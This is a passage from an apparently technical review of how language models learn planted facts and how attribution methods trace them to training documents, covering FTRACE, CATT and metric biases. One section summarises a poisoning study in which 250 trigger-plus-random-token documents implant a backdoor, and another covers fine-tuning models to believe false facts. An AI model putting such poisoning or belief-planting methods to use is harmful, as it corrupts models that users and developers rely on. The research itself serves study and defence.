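The model was trained on between 13,000 and 19,000 passages about each text, or one every five to eight training steps, depending on how long the GPT-4.1 nano paraphrases were. Only 10,000 paraphrases of each text existed, so some passages probably appeared more than once.

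This estimate applies to one procedure and is not necessarily a minimum. The algorithm had to keep the probability on a rising line throughout training, so it had to keep making up for forgetting, and a schedule that saved the passages for the end might have needed far fewer. Bordt and Pawelczyk add that the insertion rate varied and that text from a small model may be less informative than natural text. Even so, mentions about 13 million tokens apart produced only a 25% success rate, while the learnability threshold, the spacing at which the model forgets everything between mentions, was around 105 billion tokens.

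### Counting exposures one fact at a time

Other experiments fix the number of exposures in advance and look for how many the model needs before it starts to answer. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, invented people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer, and split them into nine groups that appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. Each appearance was a six-sentence biography, with the sentences in random order and each written from one of five templates. This allows about 11 million versions of one biography, so nearly every exposure was a distinct document. To test recall, the researchers cut off a training template just before the answer and checked the model's next token.

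In one version, the biographies of 20,000 people made up 7% of a billion tokens of web text, and the model had about 42 million parameters. The model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall climbed from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. When the training data consisted only of biographies, recall at the end of training rose most steeply between two and four exposures. Mixing the biographies with unrelated text thus seems to considerably raise the number of exposures needed, although the two set-ups also differed in vocabulary and length of training.

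Numerical precision, the paper's main subject, also changed how many exposures a model needed. On web text, models trained with 4-bit multiplication needed about 1.5 times as many exposures as models trained with 16-bit. Their average losses on held-out text differed by only 2%, so a developer who tracked only the loss would miss the difference in exposures.

The range of 10 to 100 is hundreds of times lower than the figure for OLMo-2-1B, partly because continuing a familiar template is easier than answering a new question. OLMo-2-1B's corpus is also 210 times as large. The results are much closer when measured by frequency: 32 exposures in a billion tokens is one every 31 million tokens, compared with about one every 13 million for OLMo-2-1B. Two experiments with such different models can't establish a rule, but they raise the question of whether learning depends on the number of documents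 or their frequency.

### Does the number grow with the corpus?

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested this at a larger scale. They randomly assigned texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens, then trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger corpus on nearly every task. The larger model memorised texts after fewer copies than the smaller model.

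Timing also mattered. The final 1-billion-parameter model did not retain the insertions when they all came in the first quarter of training. When they all came in the last quarter, it retained more than when the same insertions were spread evenly. A document count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the documents appeared in training.

A single copy sometimes had an effect. On PopQA, a collection of short factual questions, inserting one copy of a question and its answer raised the accuracy of models trained on 100 billion tokens. But the test repeated the inserted question, and PopQA's questions are about real entities that could also have appeared elsewhere in the training data. Answering a reworded question about an invented fact is harder.

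Observations of existing models also suggest that recall improves with model size and with how often a topic appears in training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) checked more than 8,900 scholarly references produced by 38 models. Recall quality followed an S-shaped curve in a combination of model size and topic frequency, both on logarithmic scales. The two variables explained 60% of the variance across 16 models from four families. A larger model can apparently make up for a rarer topic, at least on average.

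Experiments on data poisoning seem to contradict the dilution result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. It succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

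Planting 250 documents also worked when the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models were trained on half and on double the usual amount of text. This suggests that larger models' faster learning was not simply offsetting their larger corpora. At a fixed model size, this behaviour was not noticeably diluted over a fourfold range of corpus sizes, while the texts in *Hubble* were diluted over a fivefold range.

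The most likely reason is that a triggered behaviour is easier to learn than a fact. Any gibberish counts as success, so the model only has to stop predicting sensible text and does not have to store a particular answer. Every poisoned document trains this same response over hundreds of tokens. With an average of 650 random tokens each, 250 documents give about 160,000 positions to learn from. A biography in Lu and Zhang's experiment had about 63 tokens, of which the birth city took up perhaps one or two.

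An attacker tests with the exact trigger, but a person asking about a fact may use words that appear in none of the supporting documents. The answer to a factual question also competes with many others, because the corpus contains thousands of other birthplaces in similar sentences, while a rare trigger phrase has almost no competition. For these reasons, 250 documents is not a reliable estimate of how many it takes to teach a fact.

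Backdoors can also fade. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell when training continued on clean text.

### Memorised wording and usable knowledge

A model can reproduce a document without being able to use what it states, so the number of exposures needed depends on the test. In *Hubble*, 16 exact copies of a biography were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to pick out missing details with close to 100% accuracy, but only when the prompt supplied most of the rest of the biography. Given only the person's name, the model was much less accurate. Models trained on paraphrased biographies could also retrieve the details. When the biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases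 did better from the name alone than the one trained on exact copies.

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) is a dataset built to separate the two kinds of learning. GPT-4o invented 100 events and, for each, wrote a structured outline of the facts, then documents in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. It also wrote questions about them, and the multiple-choice test includes only those it could not answer without seeing the document. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fictional and 95% ordinary web text.

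Training on outlines improved accuracy on the questions least, even though the outlines state the facts most plainly and the models memorised them almost perfectly. Training on varied documents improved it most. But there were only 100 outlines, with a third held out, so the models saw each remaining outline far more often than each document, and we can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. Still, heavy repetition looks harmful in its own right, since raising the fictional share to 50% or 100% led to verbatim memorisation without any period of generalisation.

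The results for held-out events are more awkward for attribution. Some models were trained without any documents on one third of the events, but their accuracy on questions about those events rose almost as much as it did for events in the training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from the facts and how much from the general style of the invented material. A correct answer after training is therefore weak evidence that the supporting documents produced it. A planted-fact test needs a comparison with a model trained on the other invented documents but not the supporting ones.

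Even without memorising a fact's wording, a model can know it in at least two senses. It can state the answer, or it can judge whether a proposed answer is correct. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, each in ten paraphrases. They trained for many epochs and tested both abilities after each one. The models could judge answers before they could state them, and the training loss didn't show when either ability appeared. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to state the answers collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly. A true-or-false test may therefore count a fact as known when the model can't state it.

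### Distinct documents and repeated passes

In fine-tuning, researchers can use repeated passes over a few documents in place of many distinct ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on one document per false fact had a belief rate of 0.08. The rate rose to 0.28 with 100 documents and 0.32 with 500. *Believe It or Not* (2025) gives a higher number needed, 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. These experiments train models to believe false claims, some of which contradict what the models already learned, so they probably overstate the number needed for a harmless fact about an invented person.

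*Believe It or Not* also varied the number of distinct documents while holding the amount of computation constant. For plausible claims, using substantially fewer documents, with more passes over each, did not weaken the belief. For one of the more outrageous claims, going from 40,000 distinct documents to 2,000 lowered the belief score from 80% to 50%, even though 20 passes over each of the 2,000 kept the total number of exposures the same.

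This trade makes it possible to have a single-source fact that a model knows. The following table separates redundancy (m) from exposures for the settings in which a model learned something about a planted fact:

| Setting | Distinct documents (m) | Exposures per fact | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, pretraining, exact copies | 1 | 16 | Pick missing details when the prompt gave most of the biography |
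| Lu and Zhang, pretraining on web text | about 10–100 | about 10–100 | Continue a template correctly for 20–80% of facts |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk, pretraining | up to 10,000 | about 13,000–19,000 | Answer 25% of new questions |
| Yu and colleagues, fine-tuning | 1 | 200 | Give the value of an invented function 89% of the time |

A planted fact that a model learns robustly during pretraining is thus likely to be repeated across many documents. Researchers who plant facts at this stage plan for this repetition. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes 200 to 300 short documents per invented entity in each language, although earlier work had concluded that five rewordings might be enough. A planted fact with thousands of passages resembles the most widely mentioned natural facts, and the toy model's predictions for large m also apply to it.

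In fine-tuning tests, a model learns a fact from a single document because it trains on that document 200 times. Deleting the document removes all 200 exposures, while deleting a typical web page from a pretraining corpus removes one. The first deletion can wipe out the fact, and a good attribution method should predict that. But a correct prediction there is little evidence that the method could detect the influence of a page the model saw once, which may be closer to the small, fading gain in the Mars experiment.

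Exact copies fall in between. They may be spread over many files, but researchers can find and delete them all by matching the text, without an attribution method.

Some facts fall between these extremes, with just enough sources for a model to learn them. If recall in Lu and Zhang's experiment rises evenly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, from 20% at 10 exposures to 80% at 100, each doubling adds about 18 percentage points. Deleting 16 of a fact's 32 biographies would then lower recall by about 18 points on average, but deleting one would lower it by less than one point, which random differences between training runs could easily hide.

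## Benchmark scores on planted and natural facts

FTRACE, a benchmark that Akyürek and colleagues published in 2022, tests whether attribution methods can find the training documents that taught a model a fact. It has one dataset of natural facts, which are real, and one of planted facts, which are invented. BM25 word search was better than any attribution method at ranking a supporting sentence first for the natural facts, but the attribution methods beat it on the planted ones. Redundancy is one possible reason for the reversal, but the two datasets differ in several other ways.

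### Real facts and numbered entities

The real half, FTRACE-TREX, uses the T-REx corpus of Wikipedia abstracts, which are annotated with the facts each sentence states and where the two entities of each fact appear. Akyürek and colleagues made two training examples from every fact in a sentence, one with the subject hidden and one with the object hidden, and trained the model to fill the gap. They counted both as supporting examples. The queries come from LAMA, an older set of template-based factual prompts. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "FTRACE"* gives the example "Paul Ehrlich used to work in" followed by a gap, with the answer Frankfurt. FTRACE-TREX has 1.56 million training examples and 31,479 queries, with an average of 83 supporting examples per query.

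FTRACE-SYNTH has 5,000 invented entities with numbers for names. To make word matching harder, each entity has four written forms, such as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV", and each of the 37 relations has two wordings, such as "was born in" and "birth place is". The researchers linked the entities at random to make 50,000 facts, then wrote training examples that each state two of them. Combining different facts and hiding different entities produced 3.19 million examples. The queries cover 5,000 of the facts, with a stated average of 62 supporting examples each.

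The model was mT5-base, a multilingual model with 580 million parameters that fills in missing words in a text. Its three best guesses included the right answer for 24.3% of the real queries before fine-tuning and 47.4% after. On the invented facts, its accuracy rose from zero to 81%.

The main comparison on real facts covers only those that Akyürek and colleagues call "finetune-learned", meaning the right answer was not among mT5's top three guesses before fine-tuning but was its first guess afterwards. This filter reduces saturation, though a fact whose answer ranked fourth before fine-tuning still passes. It also removes many of the most repeated facts, since those mT5 had learned during pretraining had, on average, 2.5 times as many supporting examples in FTRACE-TREX as the finetune-learned ones. A fact like Curie's birthplace would probably have been excluded.

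TracIn was too slow to score every training example, so Akyürek and colleagues gave each query a pool of candidates. The pool held every supporting example, the 100 examples that BM25 ranked highest, 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 other random examples. Scoring one pool still took about 15 minutes on multiple graphics processors. Adding more unrelated examples to the pool can only worsen a method's rank for the first supporting example, so the pool scores are upper bounds for TracIn and the embedding method. BM25's scores are exact because the pool already contains the examples it ranks highest.

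This makes the result on real facts the firmer of the two. A method that loses to BM25 in the pool would also lose on the full dataset, but one that wins in the pool might not win there. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK for their TrackStar paper, its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 with small pools to 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences. They put most of the drop down to the type of gradient TRAK uses and its lack of length normalisation, weaknesses that were less visible in the small pools.

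### The reversal

These are the fine-tuned model's scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. MRR is mean reciprocal rank. Recall@10 here is the share of a fact's supporting sentences that appear in the top ten, and precision@10 is the share of the top ten that supports the fact.

| Method | Real facts: MRR | Real facts: Recall@10 | Invented facts: MRR | Invented facts: Recall@10 | Invented facts: precision@10 |
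|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 60.9 | 87.7 | 4.2 | 52.0 |
| TracIn | 48.6 | 56.0 | 100 | 8.0 | 99.5 |
| Embedding similarity | 64.3 | 57.9 | 99.6 | 7.8 | 97.1 |

On real facts, TracIn was 29 points behind BM25 in MRR but only 5 points behind in Recall@10. Adding the TracIn and embedding scores gave a Recall@10 of 61.7, slightly above BM25. So BM25 was much better at ranking a supporting sentence near the top, but all the methods found about the same share of the supporting sentences in their top ten results.

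TracIn also did better on real facts with checkpoints from pretraining (an MRR of 62.4) than with checkpoints from the fine-tuning run that taught the facts. This makes it harder to interpret its scores as influence. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model was more saturated.

The paper offers three reasons why attribution methods did badly on real facts. The model may already have known the facts, so fine-tuning left no signal to detect. The queries and the Wikipedia sentences share many words, which helps BM25. Because similar sentences appeared in pretraining, the influence "could be distributed over multiple examples", with a weak signal from each.

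The last of these claims is about redundancy, but the labelled documents don't account for it, because both datasets average tens of supporting examples per fact. The datasets differ in uncounted repetition. mT5's pretraining had already included the T-REx abstracts, along with any other web pages that restate the same facts. The invented facts appeared nowhere before fine-tuning, so the labelled examples are their only sources.

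FTRACE-SYNTH removes both prior knowledge and uncounted sources, reduces word overlap, and replaces Wikipedia prose with short formulaic sentences. Any of these changes could have produced the reversal. A test of redundancy alone would use invented facts throughout and vary only the number of documents that state each one, which Akyürek and colleagues didn't do.

The results on the invented half are, if anything, evidence that an attribution method can work despite repetition in the training data. For facts with dozens of supporting examples, almost all of TracIn's top ten results were supporting examples. This is consistent with the algebra of gradient dot products, which do not shrink as m grows. A method like TRAK, whose scores do shrink, might have done worse on the same data.

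### Does BM25 win on natural facts and lose on planted ones?

Later tests do not support a general rule. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on FTRACE-TREX with 100 queries and one fixed pool of 10,000 examples. It measured F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. BM25 scored 0.40 and TracIn 0.02. *DATE-LM* also found BM25 far ahead of the gradient methods when each FTRACE-TREX fact had ten supporting examples.

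TracIn collapsed in the first of these tests partly because of how Chen and colleagues counted supporting examples. The gradient of a fill-the-gap example depends on which word is missing, so two copies of one sentence with different gaps can have unrelated gradients. TracIn tended to find only the examples with the same missing word as the query. Chen and colleagues counted every masked version that states the fact, so a method that found only one version lost recall. Akyürek and colleagues graded whole sentences and gave each one the best score among its masked versions, so one high-scoring version was enough.

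But BM25 can also lose on natural facts. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a test of influence functions that scores training text by the difference between two statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". The shared words cancel out, leaving BM25 only "France" and "Germany" to match, so it ranks passages that mention France alone about as high as passages that mention both Paris and France. The best influence method beat BM25, but its precision@10 on facts was still at most 35% on a sample of the Common Corpus dataset and 26% on Wikipedia, compared with up to 86% for sentences with the grammatical construction "there is".

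BM25 can also score highest on planted facts. It did so on Yu and colleagues' invented functions because each function has a unique name that appears in both the query and the supporting documents. Yu and colleagues argue that such benchmarks disagree about BM25 because they differ in corpus, query wording and task at once. BM25's performance seems to depend more on whether the query and its sources share distinctive words than on whether the fact is real.

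### A recall of 8% at 99.5% precision

The invented facts in FTRACE show how misleading a single score can be. TracIn's Recall@10 was 8%, which looks like failure, although 99.5% of its top ten were correct. The top ten can hold at most ten of a fact's m supporting documents, so

$$\text{Recall@10} = \frac{\text{hits in the top ten}}{m} \le \frac{10}{m}$$

If each fact had 62 supporting examples, the maximum recall would be 16%, and TracIn, with 9.95 hits, would have scored 16.0%. It scored 8.02%, which implies that m, the number of supporting examples per fact, is about 124 (9.95/0.0802). BM25's 5.20 hits and 4.20% recall also imply 124, as do the results for the other three methods that Akyürek and colleagues tested. The size of the dataset gives a similar figure, because 3.19 million examples with two facts each, spread over 50,000 facts, make about 128 per fact.

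The implied number is m = 124, twice the stated average of 62. The most likely reason is a difference in counting, perhaps with hidden-subject and hidden-object examples treated separately. With m = 124, the highest possible Recall@10 is 8.06%, so TracIn was almost perfect by this measure.

On real facts, BM25 reached a Recall@10 of 60.9%, higher than the average of 83 supporting examples per query would suggest. If every query had 83, Recall@10 could not exceed 12%, so the number of examples must vary widely between queries. Even if BM25 had found every source for the queries with fewer than 83, those queries would have to make up at least 55% of the total for the average score to reach 60.9%. Grading by sentence lowers the counts somewhat, since several masked examples come from one sentence, but halving the counts would raise the ceiling only to 24%.

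Most real facts in the main comparison thus had fewer labelled sources than the average, and often far fewer than the 124 for each planted fact. The planted facts were probably repeated more often than the real ones in the fine-tuning data.

### What repetition does to each score

Even a method that ranks documents at random gets a higher MRR when more documents state the fact. If m of n documents state the fact and the order is random, the highest-placed of them has an average position of (n + 1)/(m + 1). For a thousand documents, that is about 500 when one document states the fact and about 20 when fifty do. The table gives the expected scores for a random ranking and for a perfect one, which places all m supporting documents first.

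| Among 1,000 documents | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random: average rank of the first supporting document | 500 | 91 | 20 |
| Random: MRR | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.158 |
| Random: share of facts with a hit in the top ten | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Random: Recall@10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Random: Recall@N | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Perfect: MRR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect: share of facts with a hit in the top ten | 100% | 100% | 100% |
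| Perfect: Recall@10 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Perfect: Recall@N | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reciprocal rank and dilution therefore have opposite effects on benchmark scores. In the earlier illustration with a million documents, fifty supporting documents each stood 2 standard deviations above the noise, and about 23,000 unrelated documents outranked a typical one. If the fifty scores scatter around that level as widely as the scores of unrelated documents do, the best of them would stand about 4.2 standard deviations above the noise, and only ten or so unrelated documents would outrank it. A researcher who looks only at the first hit would see a source near rank 12 and would not learn that most of the others rank thousands of places lower.

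BM25's MRR was 10 points higher on the invented facts than on real facts, although the numbered names were meant to make word matching harder. If the four written forms occur equally often, about 31 of a fact's 124 supporting examples name the subject in the same form as the query, and about eight name both the subject and the object in the same forms. BM25 needs to rank only one of those eight first to get a perfect MRR, which may partly explain the higher score. Its precision@10 of 52% better reflects how much the varied names hurt it.

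A comparison within FTRACE-TREX shows how hard such effects are to separate. Fine-tuned TracIn had an MRR of 64.2 on facts that mT5 learned during pretraining and 48.6 on facts it learned during fine-tuning, the opposite of what saturation would produce. The pretraining facts had more supporting examples, which makes it easier to rank one of them near the top, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that the comparison may therefore not be informative. But BM25 scored 77.6 on both groups, so the number of sources can't be the only cause.

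The TrackStar experiments define "recall@10" as the share of facts with at least one correct document in the top ten, which has the same bias as MRR. Akyürek and colleagues measured the share of a fact's sources that appear in the top ten. The two measures are equal for a fact with one source. For a fact with 124 sources, one correct document in the top ten scores 100% by the TrackStar definition and 0.8% by the other, so comparing published values requires checking which definition each paper used.

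The same difficulty arises in other kinds of document search. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) favors recall and F1 over MRR because MRR considers only the first relevant document. BM25 had a higher MRR on ClimateFEVER, a set of climate claims, than on SciFact, a set of scientific claims (0.238 against 0.159). But it scored lower on ClimateFEVER than on SciFact (0.193 against 0.211) by nDCG@10, which gives credit for every relevant document in the top ten and more credit for higher places. Which dataset looks easier for BM25 therefore depends on the score used.

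Recall@N, Yu and colleagues' measure, sets the cut-off to the number of supporting documents, m. A perfect method scores 100% at any m, which makes Recall@N the fairest of these measures for comparing facts with different redundancy. It still has two small biases. First, the expected score of a random ranking is m/n, which rises with m, although this hardly matters in a large corpus. Second, the score for a single-source fact is all or nothing. A method that ranks the only source second scores zero, while a method that ranks fifty sources second to fifty-first scores 98%. A method with many near misses would look worse on single-source facts for that reason alone.

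An alternative is to average the reciprocal ranks of all the supporting documents, as *TRACE* (2026) does for searches of digital archives. This lowers the score of a system that ranks the easiest document high and the others low. But a perfect ranking no longer scores 1 when a fact has several sources. With ten sources, the best possible score is the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, which is 0.29, and with fifty sources it is 0.09. The measure suits comparisons between methods on the same facts, but scores would fall as the number of sources grows even if the system ranked them equally well.

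### Supporting documents without a label

All these scores depend on researchers knowing every document that states the fact. They know this for an invented fact because they wrote the documents, but their list for a real fact is usually incomplete. When a method finds a supporting document that is missing from the list, the result counts as an error.

The loss can be large even for a faultless method. Suppose twenty sentences state a fact, the list includes ten of them at random, and a method ranks all twenty above everything else in no particular order:

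- Half of the top ten have a label, so precision@10 is 50%.
- Recall@N is also 50%, because N is ten, the number of labelled sentences.
- The first labelled sentence is not always at the top, and the expected reciprocal rank is 0.70.

If only five of the twenty sentences are on the list, the first two scores fall to 25% and the reciprocal rank to 0.47. On a planted fact with the same twenty sentences and a complete list, the method would score 100%, 100% and 1. A researcher could easily mistake this effect of the incomplete list for an effect of natural facts on attribution.

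Missing labels may lower some methods' scores more than others. The T-REx annotations mark the position of both entities, so a sentence that calls Marie Curie "she" is more likely to lack a label than one that gives her full name. BM25 would seldom rank the sentence with "she" high. An attribution method might, and its score would then drop even though the answer was correct. Incomplete labels could therefore account for some of BM25's lead on real facts, though nobody has measured how much.

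T-REx also contains labels that look wrong. One FTRACE query asks what instrument Kenneth Leighton plays, and the answer is the piano. A sentence labeled as support says that he was a composer and wrote a prize-winning fantasia for piano, but not that he played it. BM25 ranked versions of this sentence highly and got credit for them. Chen and colleagues found a similar case in a query about the President of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's head of government. The dataset lists as support a sentence about a former governor of Taiwan Province that never mentions the office. Such errors lower the recall of any method that correctly leaves these sentences out.

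One remedy is to check the sources by hand. Chen and colleagues also ran their test on VITAMINC, which pairs claims with passages from Wikipedia revisions. Because a claim might have more supporting passages than its label showed, they inspected the sources for 100 queries and used only those queries. Manual checking is feasible for 10,000 passages but not for a pretraining corpus.

The same problem arises when people search a single long document. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tests systems that answer questions about illustrated documents. Benchmarks for this task usually mark one region as the source of each answer. In a selected set of 157 facts, 59 also appeared elsewhere in the document, 56 of them on a different page. When a fact is repeated, covering the marked region may leave the answer unchanged, and a system that correctly cites another copy gets no credit.

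A second model can replace the hand check, as in the TrackStar experiments on web text, but its mistakes can favour particular methods. The documents ranked highest by a plain gradient dot product were almost all long, irrelevant passages, which the judging model wrongly accepted as support. Chang and colleagues omitted this method's retrieval scores and estimated that the true values were close to zero. False positives were fairly rare for the other methods, so the judge's average error rate would not have revealed the problem.

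## Experiments that vary the number of documents per planted fact

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), released in October 2026, to isolate the effect of redundancy, which FTRACE can't do. They wrote the same invented facts into training collections of different sizes, fine-tuned a model on each collection and measured how well attribution methods found the supporting documents.

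### Function bindings and routing rules

In the first task, function bindings, each fact describes an invented function that returns the same value for every integer. For example, f2 always returns the symbol v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven genres, including tutorials, cheat sheets and annotated test files. Each document has 109 to 170 words and works through four example inputs. The test questions have the form "The output of f2(67) is", with inputs from 1 to 100. A filter kept the phrase "the output of" and all inputs in that range out of the documents, so a model can't answer by continuing a memorised sentence.

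In the second task, each fact is a rule for sorting one category of everyday objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. A suitcase might go to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar if it doesn't, regardless of its other three properties. Each document lists eight worked cases and then states the rule in words. The questions use a noun that no document contains, such as "valise", and a combination of properties that no worked case shows.

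Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to each layer. The main experiment has 50 facts, with 1, 5, 10, 30 or 50 documents for each. The number of documents per fact is called its redundancy, m (CATT calls it N, hence "Recall@N"). The larger collections contain the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues trained three models on each collection, changing only the order of the training data. The routing task starts at three documents per fact because the model learned almost nothing from one.

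With 50 facts, each fact's documents always make up a fiftieth of the collection, so a random ranking has a Recall@N of 0.02 at every m. This removes the bias of a fixed-size collection, where the chance score rises with m. But the collection has to grow from 50 documents to 2,500 as m rises from 1 to 50.

### Recall as the documents multiply

These are the Recall@N scores (from 0 to 1) on function bindings, using each method's usual way of scoring documents. Grad-Dot is the plain gradient dot product. Dense TRAK compresses the whole gradient at once, to either 4,000 or 126,976 numbers, and layerwise TRAK compresses each layer separately.

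| Method | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 30 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense TRAK, 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Dense TRAK, 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Layerwise TRAK | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
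| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The three versions of TRAK lose between 46 and 81 points, and EK-FAC loses 25. Grad-Dot and TracIn both score higher at m = 50 than at m = 1, and Grad-Dot is already at chance with a single document, so redundancy did not cause their problems. Yu and colleagues' conclusion that redundancy consistently degrades attribution is therefore too strong.

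A second version of the function task adds one distractor for every supporting document. Each distractor is a single line in the form of the test question, such as "The output of g2(41) is v2", that gives the right answer for the wrong function. With distractors added, no version of TRAK scored above 0.01 at any m, and EK-FAC scored between 0.01 and 0.18. BM25 fell from 1.00 to 0.89 at m = 50, probably because about 25 of the 2,500 distractors contain the question's input number at that m.

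Recall@N counts a retrieved distractor as an error because the distractor doesn't state the fact. But the distractor trains the model to finish a sentence of this form with this exact symbol, so it may well have influenced the answer. A method that scores low on this version is therefore poor at finding statements of the fact, but it may still estimate influence well.

On the routing rules, no gradient method scored above 0.32, and scores did not fall steadily as the number of documents grew. EK-FAC scored 0.26 with three documents, 0.32 with ten, 0.05 with thirty and 0.12 with fifty. TrackStar's score roughly doubled, from 0.05 to 0.11. Models also learned the rules better from more documents, which may have offset some of the harm from redundancy, since an attribution method has little to trace when a model has barely learned a rule.

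### Token dilution

The usual document score averages over all the document's tokens, around 240 in CATT, of which only a few carry the fact. Yu and colleagues split each document's score into a contribution from every token. In one supporting document for a function, the tokens that answered the question contributed little, and the document ranked 582nd out of 1,000. In a routing document that ranked 1,499th out of 1,500, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly names of items. Yu and colleagues call this the dilution phenomenon, in which the few useful tokens have little effect on an average over many irrelevant ones.

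The confidence factor 1 − p adds to the problem because it is small for the answer symbol, which the trained model already predicts well. Yu and colleagues counted how often that symbol was among a document's ten highest-scoring tokens. With cross-entropy gradients, it appeared there 0.2 to 1.3 times as often as expected from its frequency in the document, which is roughly chance. With log-odds gradients, which lack the factor, it appeared 5 to 11 times as often as expected.

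Their repair computes the document gradients from the negative log-odds and scores each document by the mean of its ten highest-scoring tokens. They tested these two parts separately, so we can see how much each contributes. The scores below are averages over the values of m.

| Task and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens (mean) | Log-odds, all tokens (sum) | Log-odds, top ten |
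|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, Grad-Dot | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Routing rules, Grad-Dot | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Routing rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

For Grad-Dot on plain function bindings, the confidence factor caused nearly all of the low recall. Changing the loss raised recall from 0.07 to 0.99, even though the score still averaged over every token, while selecting the top ten tokens under cross-entropy raised it only to 0.12. Token selection alone helped EK-FAC much more, raising recall from 0.59 to 0.89. Dilution by irrelevant tokens is therefore a fair description of EK-FAC's problem, but Grad-Dot's looks more like saturation.

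With distractors, the division by length also matters. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a supporting document about 240, so averaging favours the distractor, whose answer token has much less text around it. Under log-odds, Grad-Dot scored 0.05 with the mean and 0.85 with the sum. *Under the Influence* describes a similar bias towards short texts in Wikipedia. In its factual tests, 22% of one influence method's top-ten sentences had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The likely cause there is a different step, which scales every gradient to length one and so gives a single name more weight in a very short text. TrackStar uses the same step, and its recall with distractors was only 0.13 after the repair. Yu and colleagues also suspect this step, but did not check.

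TRAK's factor of 1 − p̄ is another reason it fails with distractors. The models had memorised the supporting documents, so the factor was 0.007 to 0.009 for those documents, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors. This difference alone raised a distractor's score about 20 to 30 times relative to a supporting document's.

### What the repair does not fix

After the repair, Grad-Dot and EK-FAC had a recall of at least 0.99 on function bindings at every m. TracIn, which has no separate token scores in its exact form, reached 1.00 with only the change of loss. TrackStar averaged 0.96 and layerwise TRAK 0.87. Yu and colleagues could apply both changes to six methods, which gained between 35 points (TrackStar) and 72 points (Grad-Dot) across all tasks.

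Dense TRAK gained almost nothing. It already uses log-odds gradients, and its compression mixes all the tokens together, so there are no token scores to select from. The only remaining change was to drop its confidence factor. Its recall still fell from 0.89 with one document to 0.07 with fifty, and the wider version's fell from 0.97 to 0.52.

The routing rules also remained hard. SOURCE, which approximates the effect of each stretch of training between saved checkpoints, has no token scores, so the table gives its results only for the change in loss.

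| Routing rules | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 30 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on new cases | 69% | 76% | 88% | 90% | 96% |
| EK-FAC, repaired | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| TrackStar, repaired | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| SOURCE, repaired | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

EK-FAC got worse with more documents, while TrackStar and SOURCE got better. Their scores start so low that the extra learning may matter more for them than any dilution. The EK-FAC results also varied a lot between the three models, with a standard deviation of 0.15 at m = 50.

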